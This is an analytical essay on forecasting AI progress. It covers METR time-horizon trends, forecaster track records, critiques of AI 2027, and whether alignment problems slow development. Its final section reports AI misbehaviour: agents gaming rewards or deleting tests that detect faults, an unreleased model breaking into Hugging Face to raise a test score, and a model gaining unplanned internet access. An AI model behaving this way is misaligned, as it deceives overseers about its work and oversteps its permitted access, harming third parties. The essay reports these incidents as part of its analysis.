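A company that needs work to be right 99 times in 100 can trust this "four-hour" system only with tasks of two or three minutes. But if α rises and β stays the same, the horizons in every row double together. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates and expects the same at higher reliability, though it would need many more short tasks to check this.

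Unreliability is already part of the trend. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it completes a 69-step task half the time. With half the error rate, it could complete a 138-step task just as often. Longer horizons partly reflect falling error rates, so anyone who thinks unreliability will stop the trend needs a reason to think error rates will stop falling.

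Some failures happen on every attempt, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

### How solid is the trend?

METR has revised its estimate of the doubling time several times. The middle three rows come from its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*.

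| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| March 2025, for 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026, for models since 2019 | 196 days |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026, for models since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months |

The last figure is from the update by Kinniment and colleagues. There is fairly good agreement that progress sped up after 2023, but less on how much. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, and called this only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

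The choice of tasks affects the measured trend. In January METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take.

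By then the best systems could do nearly everything in METR's task set, which made them hard to rank. Cotra (2026) had to abandon a year-end forecast within two months. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress. The November update added much longer tasks.

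The human times may also contain errors. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often comes from only a few attempts and leaves out people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

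If every human time is too short by the same factor, correcting the error shifts the whole line but doesn't change its slope. At the recent pace, even a factor of 2.3 would move the dates by only about four months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of METR's trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than a typical expert. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks are timed correctly, but a typical expert needs 32 hours for the tasks it lists as 16 hours. Then progress that METR records as going from one hour to 16 really went from one hour to 32. That is five doublings instead of four, so METR's doubling time is too long by a quarter and AI has been improving faster than its graph shows.

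### Is every doubling the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether a tenfold increase in time horizon is the same achievement at any starting point. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a curve fitted to the data, so difficulty could rise faster at some task lengths than at others. Their fullest version also gave each task its own difficulty, since two tasks that both take people an hour can be very different for an AI system.

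The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A system that succeeds half the time on two-minute tasks therefore does almost as well on 30-minute ones, so a slight improvement greatly lengthens its horizon. This makes raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted the data better than METR's method when they held back a fifth of it at a time and predicted that part from the rest.

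This is a measured example of the problem Lewis described, that no scale of AI ability has equal steps. It doesn't refute exponential growth in the horizon, which they say they aren't challenging, but it does affect what that growth means. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in early 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025. Much of the progress in those two years was therefore across the easy stretch.

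Growth sped up once systems got past the easy stretch, when it should have slowed if that stretch had been responsible for the trend. By METR's revised figures, the horizon doubled about every 5.6 months between those two models and every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, released that November. These rates are rough because each uses only two models, but they suggest that the underlying improvement sped up by more than the graph shows. For tasks much longer than a day, there is too little data to know how much improvement another doubling represents.

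### Work that a computer can't mark

METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with complete instructions, and a program checks the answers. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster. In METR's own research, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

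The difference is larger for long projects. METR (2026) notes that most human work lasting months requires collaboration, while none of its tasks involved back-and-forth with a person. It therefore can't say whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace an employee for three years or would need a manager's feedback along the way.

For the November update, METR added tasks that require more judgement. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. In another, the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best systems had improved at designing tests, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". This shows progress but not its speed,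 because nobody knows how far apart the grades are.

AI may also improve more slowly at messy work, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence from real work. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied a lot with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs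 finished models.

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can save a lot of time or none, depending on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task and does it by hand if the agent fails. On average, the agent saves 46% of three hours, or 83 minutes, before counting the time spent writing the instructions and checking the answer. Using the agent is therefore well worthwhile if those steps take half an hour, but not if they take an hour and a half. In March, they had to take less than 41 minutes for the agent to save any time. A steady rise in success can therefore produce a sudden rise in use once agents start saving time overall, which happens later for work that is hard to check.

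Speeding up tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier post in the same series, says the company's agents can now do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. But OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

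### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam compared the time horizon implied by a model's index score with the length of task the same model could do inside OpenAI or Google, and found that they differed by factors of 33 and 41. He also tested two other predictions against the companies' data. All of his figures are for an 80% success rate.

| Prediction | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's |
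|---|---|---|
| Index score of the same model | 33 | 41 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Best model available on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

*AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's forecast of very rapid AI progress. In the last row, Naam gives a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies that the actual horizon was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. The first row is the fairest test of METR's measure because it compares each model with itself. The larger ratios also include differences between models, or errors in a forecast made in 2025.

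The comparison assumes that the conversion from index scores still works for the latest models, whose horizons METR struggled to measure directly. It also assumes that OpenAI and METR mean the same thing by an hour of human work. If OpenAI timed its tasks by how long its own researchers would take, and they work three times as fast as METR's newcomers, then the difference in timing accounts for a factor of 3 in the 33.

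Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that the index may not be the best measure to convert from. A different measure could change the size of the ratios, but probably couldn't remove the gap, since METR and OpenAI independently report that AI systems do worse on messier work.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's own model does so much worse on OpenAI's tasks than its index score predicts.

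The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. METR removes broken or confusing tasks, but employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, or forget to give the agent access to a file it needs. Even a few such requests greatly shorten the 80% horizon. The next table shows this for the same imaginary system, which has a 50% horizon of four hours on possible tasks.

| Share of requests that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
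|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 19% | 2.5 hours | 3 minutes |
| 20% | 2.4 hours | None |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the measured 80% horizon is a quarter of its true value, while the 50% horizon falls by less than a third. Together with a threefold difference in clocks, that would explain a factor of 12 out of Naam's 33. The 15% and the threefold difference are both guesses, and the real numbers could be much smaller.

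OpenAI's figures fit this pattern to some extent. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of somewhere around two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. In the imaginary system without impossible requests, the ratio was four. OpenAI's agents fail at short tasks more often than METR's curve would predict, whether because of bad requests, missing context or their own mistakes. An employer has to deal with all of these failures, but only the agents' mistakes clearly reflect the AI's ability.

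### A lower level or slower growth?

Naam claims that AI systems do much worse at real work than their benchmark results suggest. Naam also claims that real-world performance is improving more slowly than benchmark results, so the gap is getting wider. These two claims have very different consequences.

If the gap stays the same, it only delays the trend:

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work is 18 months behind the benchmark. That lag is important for planning next year but makes little difference to a forecast for the 2030s. Even a factor of 133 would mean a delay of only 25 months.

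Slower growth matters much more. If the benchmark's 80% horizon is 6.6 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month (167 hours) in 1.4 years. The horizon for real work starts at 12 minutes.

| Doubling time for real work | Gap after two years | Time until the real-work horizon is a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33 | 2.9 years |
| 7 months | 310 | 5.7 years |
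| 14 months | 1,020 | 11.3 years |

In the second row, messy work has kept to the original seven-month pace and only checkable tasks have sped up. In that case, the benchmark forecast is wrong by more than four years, and the error grows with the length of the forecast. A forecaster in that position should extrapolate from the record of real work instead of the benchmark, if enough of that record exists.

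There is hardly any evidence so far that the gap is widening. Naam cites OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. But four months is a very short record, and the table of impossible requests shows how easily an 80% horizon can mislead. If the share of impossible requests rose from 10% to 15% while the agents' true horizon doubled, the measured 80% horizon wouldn't change. The same could happen if employees gave better agents harder tasks, and OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work.

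The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests faster growth. It rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, which nearly triples the odds of success. If doubling a task's length halves the odds, the 50% horizon doubled about every four and a half months. If difficulty rises more slowly with length on OpenAI's tasks, as the wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons suggests, the 50% horizon doubled in under three months. That range includes METR's 3.6 months. But the estimate uses only two data points from one company, so it can't show that the gap is constant.

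The evidence for a large gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a widening one. Training on checkable answers gives a good reason to expect some widening, and a forecaster could reasonably give real weight to the second row of the table. A company could test whether the gap is widening by keeping a fixed set of messy tasks, having people judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and repeating this with every new model. Even then, the answer may take a while. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

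### Abilities that aren't in the data yet

Forecasters who extend poor results on messy tasks in a straight line can also expect too little progress, because scores on AI tests have rarely risen that way. Erdil argues that current systems would do badly on a good test of remote office work, so a straight line through their scores might not reach the top score for decades or even centuries.

Success rates near zero are misleading. Suppose an AI system completes 1% of messy projects of a certain kind, and its odds of success double every 3.6 months.

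| Months from now | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3.6 | 2% |
| 7.2 | 4% |
| 10.8 | 7% |
| 14.4 | 14% |
| 18 | 24% |
| 21.6 | 39% |
| 25.2 | 56% |

After nearly 11 months, the success rate has risen by only about six percentage points, and a straight line would put 50% more than six years away. If the odds keep doubling, the rate would reach 50% in a little over one more year. This doesn't show that the odds will keep doubling, but it does mean a low success rate is weak evidence of a long wait.

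Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started with the tasks that language models could already help with, about 20% of the total by wages. He assumed that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost and would make each about 15% cheaper. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a slightly better version of the AI of 2024. But it leaves out every task that AI becomes able to do later, and he expects most of the economic gains to come from those.

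For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil suggests starting from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation is enough. By his estimate, developers already have as much computing power and data as a person uses in a lifetime but lack an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one could take between about 10³⁰ operations, an upper limit on what developers have used so far, and 10⁴⁵, a generous allowance for what evolution used. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, and developers increase their total a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the 15 and have a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution didn't.

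The 20% comes almost entirely from assuming that every power of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for that assumption. A forecaster who thought the answer was probably near the bottom of the range would get a much higher number. The calculation is still useful to anyone who assumes that an ability AI lacks today will take decades to appear, because it shows that a much earlier date is compatible with what is known about the brain.

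## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been most accurate?

People who expected fast progress have usually made more accurate predictions about AI test scores, revenue and time horizons, judging by the predictions whose dates have passed. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, have been among the furthest off. Most forecasts about AI doing whole jobs, including Erdil's 20%, can't be scored yet.

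### Tournaments and surveys

In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and related technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
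|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better in every row, although they gave three of the four results a chance of 25% or less. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts may be optimistic about their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field is AI. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

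Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on tests such as MATH. It reports that the experts had corrected for this by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

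A more enthusiastic group did much better. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people, most of them followers of the website AI Digest, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly junior, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting scores below include o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced just before the survey year began.

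| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
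| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, an average of 81% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who responded before o3 came out and about 10% too high among those who responded afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled out.

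Todd reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what those leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive. Most members of a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025 thought METR's 80% time horizon would reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

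The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd mostly blames his errors on how he chose between two trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often set forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster pace continued, which made those forecasts too low.

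### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. Her next forecast looked badly out of date within two months. On 14 January 2026, the best measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending METR's trend since 2019 gave Cotra a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours.

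Forecasts based on METR's record vary widely depending on which years are included. Each row projects 13 months ahead from five hours in November 2025.

| Part of the record used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original estimate | 7 months | 18 hours |
| Since 2023, revised estimate | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024, revised estimate | 89 days | 109 hours |

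Cotra may not have had the revised estimates when she made her forecast. Her median was close to the first row, and she gave only about a one in five chance to the second row or anything faster. By March she expected more than 100 hours, which is roughly the third row. Her mistake was giving too much weight to the older part of the trend, rather than extrapolating at all, and her range was probably too narrow. The rough formula for AI based on Farmer and Lafond's cost data would have put the middle 60% of outcomes between about 10 and 55 hours.

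METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was weaker evidence against the slow trend than it looked. The slow trend predicted a horizon of about 6.4 hours in February, which is inside METR's very wide range for the model. Cotra knew this and also relied on other evidence, which gave better reasons to abandon the slow trend. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents elsewhere had written a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer.

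Forecasting from the most recent years does not always work, and it would have failed in 2025. In the same post that estimated the 2025 doubling time, ryan_greenblatt mentioned having seen good arguments for a very fast year, with a horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. If METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is right, models reached eight hours about six months later.

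### Forecasts that were too early

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, graded its first nine months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which left the world roughly three months behind the scenario by the end of 2025. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October rather than June, as they had predicted. Its annualized revenue exceeded their prediction,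 at $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

They got 65% by averaging over categories, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. They later raised the overall figure to about 75%, and by August 2026 put it at 70% to 90%. People can easily be generous when grading their own forecasts, but they published their spreadsheet, so others can check the grades. The scenario's revenue forecast has since turned out much too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

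Other famous predictions did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has settled five forecasts and counts one as a success, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics. AI did not make radiologists obsolete by 2021. By the end of 2025, it was not writing 90% of code, it was not smarter than any human, and AI agents had not joined the workforce in the way that OpenAI's chief executive had predicted.

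This seems to contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since three of the four misses came from leaders of AI companies. But the ledger is a deliberate collection of the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, which Todd would treat as a small error. The list therefore doesn't separate small errors in timing from predictions that never come true, a difference that matters a lot to someone deciding whether to train as a radiologist.

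### The curve behind *AI 2027*

A scenario can match its first year and still rest on a bad model. The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the equations that its forecasters used to predict when AI would become a superhuman coder. In one of them, METR's 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

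4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

Under this formula, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. One forecaster set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a horizon of ten years. AI reaches that threshold in 37 months if the horizon starts at 15 minutes, and in 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the shorter starting horizon would add more than 13 years.

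The forecasters gave this curve about a 40% chance and an exponential another 40%. But in every version of the model they also assumed that AI speeds up AI research, so even the "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. When titotal projected the assumed speed-up back in time, it implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

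AI 2027 gave some reasons for expecting acceleration. People may need fewer new skills to go from month-long to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks, and growth had been faster in the last year of METR's data. titotal considered these reasons much too weak to support the particular curve AI 2027 used, and fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points to show why. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the task length was infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other.

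Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He agreed to drop one argument for acceleration, accepted that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model, and allowed the 10% to vary in a later version. He still disagreed with titotal about method. The forecasters said they preferred a second model, which depended less on the curve. titotal replied that the second model used nearly the same calculation from a later starting point and added several more guesses.

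By early 2026, time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, and at 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph. The first figure is a good result for the model but a weak test of the shape of its curve, because titotal's two curves also stay close together for the first year or so. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, including strong disagreement over how much acceleration to assume. They added one method based on revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

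Their forecast dates moved a lot during 2026. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers was late 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He had moved it to mid-2028 by April and to November 2027 by August.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest piece of evidence was a report on Anthropic in which METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration there. They calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier,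 even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

Doubling the overall rate of AI progress requires a much larger increase in research productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to supply all the extra speed. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, and maybe ten times once the easy ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which fits Cotra's arithmetic, though such reports may be inflated.

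However, METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR's researchers also saw other evidence, which Anthropic redacted, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

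Lifland and colleagues tried several other extrapolations. Most also gave 2027, and one gave mid-2028. But these relied largely on the same METR report, on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated, or on its employees' estimates of their own productivity. If Anthropic is unusual, or its employees overestimate their productivity, most of these methods will be wrong.

### Do the scores compare methods or people?

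Most of these scores only compare people with each other, but for the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also scored a simple algorithm that extended the current trend on each question. Individual forecasters failed to beat it. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no good evidence that even the median beat the algorithm.

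That is a respectable result for trend extrapolation. But individuals also failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. AI test scores are neither, so the overall result doesn't show how well the trend algorithm would have done on them.

In the surveys, people who explained why they had underestimated Cybench scores often argued from the test's difficulty instead of extending its past scores. Todd used the trend but forgot that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes suggest that careful extrapolation would have helped, although only a few dozen people gave reasons.

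Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show how much depends on whom the organisers ask. The AI Digest survey, early in 2025, had a median forecast of 40% for the end of that year. In August, Todd predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The panel expected a lower score than the survey did, despite having months of extra evidence and allowing AI another year to improve. One possible reason is that the survey used OpenAI's starting figure of about 25%, while Epoch AI's tests of the same model gave 19%, but that gap is too small to explain the whole difference.

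### How many tests is this?

The forecasting scores cover dozens of questions and hundreds of people, but nearly all the AI questions are about a single boom. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five tests tend to rise together, probably because one general ability affects all of them. So anyone who expected fast progress in 2025 would have done well on most of the questions.

If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average error is about as informative as

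n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. With a thousand questions it is still less than two. The 0.5 is a guess, but any substantial correlation has a similar effect. More questions about the same two years of AI progress therefore add little, and a better test would include years when progress disappointed people.

An earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus suggests that whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on the question. Participants underestimated AI test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy.

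In recent economic forecasts, people badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, but most correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or total economic output. Both can be true because $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.1% of world output. Revenue could grow tenfold and still be hard to see in national statistics. The output forecast was also easy to get right, since predicting no change would have been just as accurate.

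The revenue error came partly from treating two trends as one. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At the end of 2024, their annual revenue rates were about $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion. Growth of 3.5 times and ten times would have brought the total to about $28 billion a year later, close to the $30.4 billion that they and xAI reached. Many survey respondents instead multiplied the total by two or three. Even if neither company's growth rate rises, the total grows 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it. However, Todd's growth rates include the years that the forecasters were trying to predict, so this calculation is easier now than it was then.

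Accuracy over a year or two also reveals little about whose long-term views to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 did no better than people who expected this later, and the small difference could easily have been chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with the probability people gave to a catastrophe by 2100. The next batch of those questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

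## Will alignment problems yield to the same trend?

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Nobody can guarantee this yet. Forecasters can ask whether unsolved alignment will slow AI progress, and whether developers will solve it before AI systems can do irreversible harm. Continued progress wouldn't settle the second question, because AI abilities could stay on trend while alignment fell further behind.

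### Does unsolved alignment slow progress?

A company can train a larger model without solving alignment, but not without enough chips. Unsolved alignment slows progress only if it makes AI systems too unreliable to use, or if somebody decides to hold back.

Companies have a commercial reason to fix unreliable behaviour. A customer who asks an agent to repair a program doesn't want it to delete the test that detects the fault, and may switch to a rival whose agent doesn't. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees similar pressure in hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

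This pressure works best on faults that people notice. An agent that cheats without getting caught looks better to a customer than one that honestly reports failure. Training can make this worse. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable models get better at gaming the rewards they receive in reinforcement learning.

In 2026 both leading developers did hold back. During the summer an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive said the breach forced the company to pause training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by mid-August the company had paused its most advanced training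 and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company again stopped training and testing its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

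Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, so the report doesn't establish how common these views are. But it suggests how alignment problems could distort the trend data. If companies keep their best models for internal use, a graph of public models will flatten while abilities inside the companies keep rising. The companies would also lose sales, which help pay for the next data centers, so a long period without releases could eventually slow the real trend too.

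The pauses have probably changed very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and found that it pushes back dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 6% of the delay's length, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

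Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a new frontier model to improve future models. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives median estimates for both waiting periods, assuming that developers keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
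|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

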